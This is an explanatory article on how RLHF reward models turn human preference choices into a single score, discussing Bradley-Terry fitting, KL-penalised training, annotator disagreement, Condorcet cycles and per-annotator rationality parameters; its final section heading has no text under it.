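# Reward models, subjective preferences and the assumption of one correct answer

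## What does a reward model learn from people's choices?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then train an AI system to give answers that get a high reward. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model that has only learned to predict the next word of internet text does not reliably do what a user asks. To correct this, developers want a measure of how good an answer is, but for most requests nobody can write one down. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves, so RLHF turns their choices into a measure. However, people choose differently, often for good reasons, while the reward model still gives each answer a single number. Does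 using a single number assume that every case has one correct answer? If not, what does the number represent?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip. The Atari games had a true score, which the researchers hid from the learning agent and used afterwards to measure how well it had done. They also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. The backflip had no true score, so they could judge the result only by watching it. A language model's advice and poems also have no true score, so people can judge them only by reading them.

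### From choices to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to a broad range of written instructions at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers written by people, then carried out the three steps of RLHF to produce InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

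The first step is to collect choices. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. Each comparison yields a preference label, the record that an annotator chose one answer over another. (Below, a "case" is a prompt together with the answers being compared.) OpenAI instructed the contractors to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm, so they were not simply reporting their own taste.

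A preference label records little of an annotator's judgment. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, notes that annotators often mark their preference on a graded scale, but that almost everyone reduces the marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The label is then the same whether the annotator preferred an answer slightly or strongly. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or say that they could not compare the clips, and left those incomparable pairs out of the data.

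In the second step the developers fit the reward model to the labels. They need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator chooses $y$ over $y'$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability. This probability is one half when the rewards are equal, $1/(1+e^{-0.41})$ or about 0.60 when the reward for $y$ is higher by 0.41, and about 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

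Training then looks for scores under which the recorded choices would have been probable. For a label that records the choice of $y_w$ over $y_l$, the logistic loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring the average of this loss down. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 choose the first. If the first answer scores 0.41 higher, the loss is about 0.51 on each of the 60 labels that favour it and 0.92 on each of the 40 that do not, which averages to 0.67. Widening the gap to 2 cuts the loss on the 60 to 0.13 but raises it to 2.13 on the 40, and the average climbs to 0.93. The minimum lies where the predicted probability equals the observed share, 0.60. So for a single pair, with enough labels, the reward model learns how the annotators split.

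Real data are much sparser than this. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had a label from only one contractor, so the reward model had to estimate from similar cases how people would split. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well this works by training reward models on four fifths of their annotators and predicting the choices of the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Two annotators agreed about as often, in roughly 73% of comparisons. This is decent evidence that the scores carry over to other people from the same pool of contractors. The researchers described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values at large.

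Because the formula uses only the differences between rewards, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged. In statistical terms, comparisons identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average. A reward of 2.3 is therefore not the probability that an answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns against confusing the two.

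The third step trains the policy, which is the AI system seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. One could train it simply to earn the highest reward. But the reward model is an imperfect fit to limited data, and a policy under that kind of pressure tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the system as it stood after fine-tuning on demonstrations. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model seldom gave. The strength of the penalty is a number $\lambda$, and the objective is

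$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Training aims to maximize the average reward of the policy $\pi$ over the prompts, minus $\lambda$ times the policy's distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If training could reach the exact optimum, the policy would give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.41, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring answer in 60% of the cases where it gives one of the two when $\lambda = 1$, and in 98% when $\lambda = 0.1$.

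### An example with two kinds of student

An invented example will help distinguish the later arguments. Students ask an AI system how to pay for university. Answer A gives general tips. Answer B gives tips and also explains the grants open to students from low-income families. Answer C is off topic. Of these students, 60% are well off and 40% are poorer. Each student has a utility for each answer, which is a number for how good the answer is by that student's own standards. The example assumes that all students' utilities are on the same scale.

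| | Share of students | A: general tips | B: tips and grants | C: off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off students | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Poorer students | 40% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The well-off students mildly prefer A because the part about grants doesn't help them and makes the answer longer. The poorer students get little from A and a great deal from B. Every student correctly picks the answer they prefer, so A beats B by 60 to 40.

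The "best" answer can mean at least four things. It can mean the correct answer, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on what the annotators chose. If B gave the wrong income limit for a grant, it would be wrong on that point however many students liked it. It can also mean the answer most people choose, which between A and B is A. A third meaning is the answer with the highest average utility over a stated population, where the size of each student's gain or loss counts as well as its direction. Or it can mean the answer a given person prefers, in which case this prompt has no single best answer, because A is best for a well-off student and B for a poorer one.

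Preference datasets mix comparisons that a fact can settle with comparisons that are matters of taste. Liu and colleagues give a factual example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One answer named Jacob Zuma, the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator chose Ramaphosa. Lambert gives an example that depends on taste when he asks his audience which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Both comparisons would enter the training data in the same format.

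### Preferences beside checks and rubrics

For tasks with a checkable result, developers now often train without preference labels. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result determines the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers did not need a separate reward model, which would have added noise, because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous automatic check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also want to reward style or a suitable length as well as correctness, and must decide by how much.

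Written rubrics handle some of the cases in between. A rubric is a list of criteria for an answer, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. In a simple version given in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 and misses another with weight 1 scores 0.8. Each answer again gets a single number. For the students' question, someone still has to decide whether "explains grants for low-income students" belongs on the list and how much weight it gets, so a rubric makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't remove it.

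Practice in 2026 is mixed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself judges answers, using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts automatic checks first and keeps RLHF as a separate, later stage for instruction-following and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a language model, trained with a framework built on human preference data, to compare answers in pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, still uses a Bradley-Terry reward model but warns that a higher score does not always mean a better answer. Human choices are also still used to evaluate the alternatives. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises reward models for compressing preferences into an opaque number, but supports its own method by showing that it agrees better with human preferences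 on four benchmarks.

### Where the assumption of one correct answer can enter

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Developers don't write this assumption into the code explicitly, but it can enter at three points. A developer who avoids it at one may still make it at another.

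The assumption of one correct answer can enter when developers merge labels. If several annotators judge the same case, many developers keep only the majority label and discard the split as noise. The students' 60 to 40 split then becomes "A is better", as if all of them had chosen A. Where each case has a single annotator, as in most of the InstructGPT data, developers can't tell from that case alone whether others would have chosen differently.

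The assumption of one correct answer can also enter when developers fit one score for everyone, even if they keep every label. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, so A receives the same score for a well-off student as for a poorer one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a score as the output of an aggregation rule that depends on which comparisons the developers sampled and which loss they minimised. Whether using the formula commits anyone to a common truth behind the choices is contested.

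Training can also introduce the assumption when it pushes the policy towards the top score. Halpern and colleagues observe that a small difference in reward can shift a large amount of probability when the KL penalty is weak. A developer may regard the scores as only a poll of the students and still produce a system that gives A to nearly everyone and rarely mentions the grants.

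## Does giving each answer one score imply that one answer is correct?

The Bradley-Terry formula relates the probability of choosing one answer over another to the difference between their scores, and it has no term for whether either answer is true. If annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.7, A's score is higher than B's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. B could get the other 30% of the choices for several reasons, only some of which imply that the people who chose B made a mistake. Psychologists and economists had worked out most of these explanations before anyone trained a language model.

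### Three readings of a 70% choice

On one reading, each answer has a true quality that people perceive imperfectly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, set out the assumptions this requires. Every answer to a prompt has a fixed "oracle" utility, and each annotator judges it with a personal bias, then picks the answer that seems better. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. For A to win 70% of the choices, its oracle utility must be 0.85 higher than B's. People choose B when their bias favours it over A by more than 0.85, and on this reading they are wrong about which answer is better.

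*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), like Halpern and colleagues, finds that the usual procedure assumes one answer is correct. The paper also questions two prior assumptions, that each person has a preference about the answers and that the annotation task captures it. It argues that some labels come from people who had no preference until asked for one, or who had none even then.

The randomness can also be read as variation within one person. In the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, a person's impression of each option varies between occasions around a fixed centre, so the option with the lower centre sometimes makes the stronger impression. Under R. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its utility, so utilities in the ratio 7 to 3 give the first option a probability of 0.7. The reward in the Bradley-Terry formula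 is the logarithm of Luce's utility. Thurstone's impressions follow a Gaussian distribution. If the difference between two impressions has a variance of one, a 70% chance of choosing an option corresponds to a gap of 0.52 between the centres, compared with a reward gap of 0.85 under Bradley-Terry, so the size of a score depends partly on the noise the analyst assumes. Neither model requires a standard outside the person, because the choices can vary around that person's own taste. AI researchers often use a single rationality parameter to represent how much a person's choices vary.

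In a third reading, developed by economists, choices vary because people's tastes differ, and nobody needs to waver or be wrong. In the definition that *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits to Block and Marschak (1960), each person in a population has a utility function drawn from some distribution, and the probability of a choice is the share of people for whom that option has the highest utility. Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical statistical method, recalls in Access Magazine that he started from a distribution of tastes. The cost and other attributes of the options determine the point in that distribution where people switch from one option to another. If a bus fare goes up, the passengers who were closest to choosing to drive switch first. Each of them may be quite certain, and their choices are random only from the analyst's standpoint, as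 *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) puts it, because the analyst cannot see who has which taste. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, analysed this class of model in general.

The students who asked how to pay for university fit this third reading, since each of them knew which answer they preferred.

The true-quality reading and the taste reading can share the same equations. Sun and colleagues let each annotator depart from a common utility by a personal bias, while McFadden's method lets each person depart from an average utility by a personal taste. If the personal term has the same distribution, both arrive at the Bradley-Terry formula, and in both an annotator who sees the same two answers again picks the same one. The readings then differ only in whether they call the personal term a bias, which implies that the minority is mistaken, or a taste, which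 does not.

### What pooled labels can and cannot reveal

Suppose a developer has thousands of labels for one case, each from a different anonymous person, and 70% favour A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such data determine the overall balance between A and B but not what causes it. Three invented populations show how much the data leave open. In the third, people who have no preference toss a fair coin when the form makes them choose.

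| Population | Labels for A | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference | 70% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

With one label per person, the developer observes only the 70% and the 42%, which are the same in every row. More labels of the same kind would not help. Asking the same people a second time would, because the populations differ in how often people contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across people, of each person's average choice. Then

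$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier label. The gap is zero when everyone wavers in the same way and 0.42 when people are firmly divided. The coin-tossers become visible only if the form offers a "no preference" option.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, such as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. The distinction is sensible, but a developer with one anonymous label per person cannot tell whether noise or ambiguity caused a given disagreement. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other in about 27% of comparisons. Their own inconsistency could explain all of that disagreement if they had also contradicted themselves in 27% of repeated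 comparisons, but none of it if they had never done so.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the practical consequence on synthetic data. They built three kinds of case with the same pooled shares, each calling for a different response: averaging out noise, personalising the answer, or asking people further questions. A rule that used only anonymous labels chose the right response about as often as chance, and only a rule that used both repeated labels and a "no preference" option reliably chose correctly in all three. Since the researchers generated the data from their own model, the result confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how real annotators behave. Real annotators may remember their first label and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

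A developer can use repeated labels to separate wavering from stable disagreement, but not to tell whether a stable disagreement comes from a mistake or a difference in taste. Somebody who wrongly believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will pick the same wrong answer every time. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all persistent disagreement reflects legitimate differences in values.

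Even a developer who is sure that people disagree only because their tastes differ cannot reconstruct those tastes from pooled choices. Economists have known since work by Peter Fishburn in 1998 that choice shares only partly determine the distribution of preferences behind them. Suppose half of one population ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Whichever of the four answers are on offer, the same share of each population chooses any given answer. Yet people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second. A complete ranking from each person would show the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result for preference data, that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers.

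No one has to accept the taste reading either. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) show that when the preferences in a population are sufficiently uncorrelated, people who maximise no preference at all could have produced the same choices. A good fit to the data therefore does not support any one reading over the others.

### What a single score does presuppose

A developer who gives each answer one score assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calls this assumption simple scalability, meaning that how often people choose one option over another depends only on their positions on a one-dimensional utility scale. Models with weaker assumptions allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others.

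Data can contradict the assumption that one set of scores describes everyone's preferences. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of these preferences corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, so A scores 1.7 higher than C and the formula predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C. But if people differ in taste, the true share can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The 40% case occurs when 40% of people rank the answers A-B-C, 30% rank them B-C-A and 30% rank them C-A-B. Most people then prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

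The cycle is easiest to analyse with three groups of equal size:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. For a single score to reproduce this, every step round the cycle needs a difference of $\log 2$, since the odds are 2 to 1. The three steps add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. But the score differences always cancel:

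$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

No set of scores can meet both conditions. The loss is lowest when all three answers get the same score, which predicts 50% for each pair. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that uses the true shares.

This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it for majority votes. Each person in the example has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency comes only from pooling their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that one person's preferences can also be circular, when a different attribute of the answers dominates each comparison. Some training methods avoid the problem by working directly with the pairwise probabilities.

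The Bradley-Terry model and Luce's rule also imply that the odds between two answers do not depend on which other answers are available. Suppose half of users choose A and half choose B, and then A′, a paraphrase of A, is added. A's supporters would probably split between the two versions, while B would keep its half. Luce's rule with equal scores instead gives each answer a third, so B's predicted share falls from a half to a third. Halpern and colleagues point out that paraphrases are common in preference data because a language model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. They add that such near-duplicates can change the rewards of individual answers and the total probability that the policy gives to the whole group.

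All of these are assumptions about consistency. None of them requires that the answer at the top of the scale be correct.

### How much misfit comes from the single scale?

A reward model can fail to match the annotators' choices for reasons that have nothing to do with cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate two of them. Their reward model has an encoder, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small final part, which turns the embedding into a score. If two answers have the same embedding, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues then compare the model's loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ with the loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled share for every pair. The difference is the excess loss, and it splits exactly into two parts:

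$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the true pooled share for a pair, $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average share over all pairs with the same embeddings, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the share that the scores predict. The embedding loss measures the information lost when the encoder gives different answers the same embedding. The agreement cost measures how poorly $\sigma(\Delta r)$ fits $\tilde p_\phi$. Part of this misfit can come from poor training, but when the preferences form a cycle, some of it remains however well the developer trains the model.

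Dong and colleagues use the three-answer cycle as their example. An encoder that cannot tell A from C averages B's loss to A with its win over C, and gets 50% for every pair. This removes the cycle, so equal scores fit the averaged shares perfectly. A second encoder that distinguishes all three answers loses no information, but scores cannot fit the cycle it preserves. For comparisons of different answers, the first encoder has an embedding loss of 0.057 and no agreement cost, while the second has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057. Changing the encoder therefore moves the misfit from one part to the other without changing its size.

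They prove that, in general, as the embedding becomes finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They also measured both parts on three sets of human judgments: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations). On all three, embeddings with more dimensions reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

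Dong and colleagues' argument is weaker where they conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse overall. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one made, the developer can reproduce the old scores, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. If the total does rise, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. The decomposition doesn't depend on their conclusion. It is useful here because the agreement cost appears even for tastes in sushi, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A high agreement cost means that the pooled choices do not fit on one scale. It is not evidence that the annotators made errors.

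### Training with an answer key

Training against automatic checks, which Liu and colleagues call reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, does assume correct answers. Suppose the answer to a math problem is 12, and a program gives 1 to any derivation that ends in 12 and 0 to any other. If 70% of annotators prefer an elegant derivation that ends in 15 to a clumsy one that ends in 12, a reward model trained on their choices will score the elegant one higher by 0.85. The program will give the elegant one 0, however many annotators prefer it.

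One way to tell the two kinds of reward apart is that a reward learned from preference labels would change if the annotators had chosen differently, whereas a reward from an answer key would stay the same. The two can also be wrong in different ways. An answer key that lists 13 for the problem is wrong about mathematics, while a reward model that predicts 40% of annotators will choose A when 70% do is wrong about the annotators. Showing that the model is wrong about which answer is better requires a standard that does not come from the labels.

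People may treat the labels as evidence about a standard of correctness, for instance because they think most annotators can recognise a correct proof. That belief may be reasonable, but it is an additional assumption about the annotators.

An answer can be correct without being the only correct one, even where correctness is easy to check. If the answer key for a math problem lists 12, thousands of differently worded solutions can end in 12, and all of them get a score of 1.

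### How the ordering becomes a verdict

Giving each answer one score does not have to produce a single winner, because two answers can have equal scores and the policy can keep giving several different answers. Suppose three answers have rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy gives each of the two better answers about 42% of the time and the third about 16%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the third answer almost disappears, and the policy gives each of the other two about half the time.

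However, a tie can hide strong disagreement. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes two annotators who compare coffees served at different temperatures. They have strong, opposite preferences, so for many pairs the pooled probability of preferring either coffee is close to one half. Two people with no preference about temperature would produce the same probability. A reward model that assumes a single annotator captures neither of the opposing tastes.

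Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order of the answers right, because a developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one never uses the size of the gaps between scores. Those gaps do affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. Sun and colleagues describe the target as the order of the "true" rewards, but their training methods would run unchanged on the same labels if "true" were replaced with "pooled", so their results do not show that a true order exists.

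Two developers could fit identical reward models to the labels from the students who asked about paying for university and interpret the scores differently. The first treats the scores as an estimate of which answer is better, dismisses the 40% who chose B as label noise, and weakens the KL penalty until the policy gives A to nearly everyone. The second treats the scores as a forecast of how these students choose, and sets the penalty so that the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Both assume that the answers can be ranked in one consistent order. Only the first also assumes that A is the correct answer, which the formula does not require.

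## What counts as a rational choice when people want different things?

AI researchers often call annotators "approximately rational", meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. This requires some measure of which option is better, though it doesn't require a correct answer. When people want different things, the choice of measure determines whose choices look like mistakes.

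### Behaviour as evidence of a reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wanted robots to learn from almost anything a person does, including pushing the robot aside or switching it off. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. Rewards apply to what the robot does, not to buttons or words, so a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of a choice then rises exponentially with its reward:

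$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably a person picks the option with the highest reward. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people's choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin of the best, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$.

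When an annotator compares two answers, the options are the two answers and each stands for itself. The formula becomes

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model when $\beta = 1$. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.1$ picks it 52% of the time.

Switching a robot off is less obviously a choice between behaviours. But pressing the button corresponds to the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on. Suppose a robot with muddy wheels is bringing a drink across a white rug, and it assigns equal probability to two possible rewards. If the rug matters, carrying on is worth −2. If only the drink matters, carrying on is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With $\beta = 1$, the owner would press the button with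 probability 0.88 if the rug matters and 0.27 if it doesn't. After a press, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the rug matters from 50% to 77%. If the owner sees the mud and does nothing, the probability falls to 14% instead.

Now suppose two people live in the house. One cares about the rug and presses the button, while the other wants the drink and, on a similar trip, lets the robot carry on. Both chose well by their own standards. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under a single reward, which they call the intended reward. The robot would end up with a 35% probability that the rug matters, and whichever possibility it settled on, it would have to treat one person's choice as a mistake. "Rational" in this formalism means likely to choose what scores highest under one particular reward. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most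 systems affect several parties, and that how to combine their preferences ethically is an open problem.

### How opposed aims come to look like hesitation

The same thing happens, less visibly, when a developer fits one reward to pooled choices. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.1. Everyone has a firm preference and slips one time in ten. Dong and colleagues define the pooled probability as the average of the annotators' own probabilities, which here is

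$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The reward gap that fits this best is $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. Each annotator's own gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, in one direction or the other. The pooled score therefore describes a weak preference for A that nobody in the population has.

The developer can also read the result as a sign that the annotators are unreliable. Comparisons of these two answers reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap, so a gap of 0.32 with $\beta = 1$ (annotators who are almost indifferent) fits as well as a gap of 2.2 with $\beta = 0.15$ (annotators who choose almost at random). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, meaning options whose reward the developer already knows. But a calibration reward is itself a claim about what everyone wants. If the developer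 calibrates on questions where the annotators agree, $\beta$ comes out high, and the opposed groups then look indifferent.

This misreading affects how the reward model weighs one feature of an answer against another. Suppose every annotator in both groups chooses an answer with bullet points over the same answer without them 60% of the time. This weak preference gives a reward gap of 0.41, which is larger than the 0.32 between A and B. If the effects on reward add up, B with bullet points scores 0.08 higher than A without them, and the reward model predicts that 52% of annotators will choose it. But if each annotator's own utilities add up in the same way, only 46% will. The scores fit both original comparisons perfectly but predict the wrong majority on the new one, because the weak preference that everyone shares produces a larger reward gap than the strong preferences that nearly cancel.

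Conflicting aims can come from instructions as well as from people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not given to the reward model. In the Anthropic dataset they studied, the hidden context was which question annotators had been asked, since some judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on the whole, then tested them on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. More careful annotators would not remove these differences,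 because the two groups were answering different questions.

### A different reliability for each annotator

A common remedy is to give each annotator their own $\beta$. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues write the model as

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ belongs to annotator $i$ and the reward $r$ is common to all. This works well when people differ only in reliability. Suppose the reward gap is 1, a careful annotator has $\beta = 2.2$ and a distracted one has $\beta = 0.4$. They choose the better answer 90% and 60% of the time, and the developer can give the careful annotator's labels more weight. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting $\beta$ too high does particular damage, because the system then takes every slip as a deliberate choice. Estimating $\beta$ from data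 avoids this and even compensates for many systematic biases.

Less reliable annotators can also be useful. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out that when an annotator sometimes confuses two options of similar value, the mistakes show that the values are close, while an annotator who never errs picks the better option however small the difference. They simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 artificial annotators whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. A program that chose the annotator it expected to learn most from did better than one that always asked the most reliable annotator. It began with the reliable annotators to find out which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to find out how good or bad they were.

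Barnett and colleagues also prove that the program's beliefs converge to the true reward if every $\beta$ is positive and finite. The proof assumes that all the annotators share that reward. The restaurants in the simulation differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans, and real diners would disagree about at least two of those. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and leave annotators with different tastes to future work.

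A separate $\beta$ can't account for a difference in aims, because multiplying a reward gap by a positive number never changes its sign. In the earlier example, annotators who want A choose it with probability 0.9, and the 40% who want B choose A with probability 0.1. If A has the higher reward, no positive $\beta$ can bring the predicted probability that the second group chooses A below one half. The best available value for them is zero, at which their labels have no effect on the reward. A developer who meant to discount unreliable annotators has then excluded a minority who were as reliable as everyone else.

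A negative $\beta$ would fit the minority's choices exactly, but it would imply that the minority reliably picks the worse answer. That label is arbitrary, because reversing the reward and the sign of every $\beta$ gives the same predictions while implying that the majority picks the worse answer. With three answers, a negative $\beta$ can also fail to fit. If the shared reward ranks them A, B, C, a positive $\beta$ keeps that order and a negative one reverses it, so neither fits an annotator who ranks them B, A, C.

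Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, applied a model of this type to real annotators. They let rationality depend on a person's characteristics and interpreted a value of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. Compared with a baseline group, estimated rationality was 0.283 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64, 0.053 higher for men, 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.035 lower for people in the "other" category for religion.

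Familiarity with language models could plausibly make someone a more reliable judge, but it is much harder to see why being male would. The same coefficient would appear if men's tastes happened to be closer to the fitted reward. The confidence intervals are narrow and exclude zero, but the researchers calculated them by assuming that everyone shares one reward, so the intervals can't be evidence for that assumption. Repeated labels from the same people would better test how reliable they are.

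The survey by Liu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the PRISM analysis, is more cautious. It calls a single $\beta$ restrictive, because one person may judge some types of prompt well and others badly, and it describes models in which $\beta$ varies with context. Letting $\beta$ vary helps with uneven expertise, but if the developer lets it turn negative wherever a group's taste differs from the majority's, it no longer measures reliability and becomes a clumsy record of what people want. Personalised reward models record these preferences directly by letting the reward differ between people. The survey treats the choice between average, subgroup and individual utility as a decision made before fitting.

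### What a better-informed person would choose

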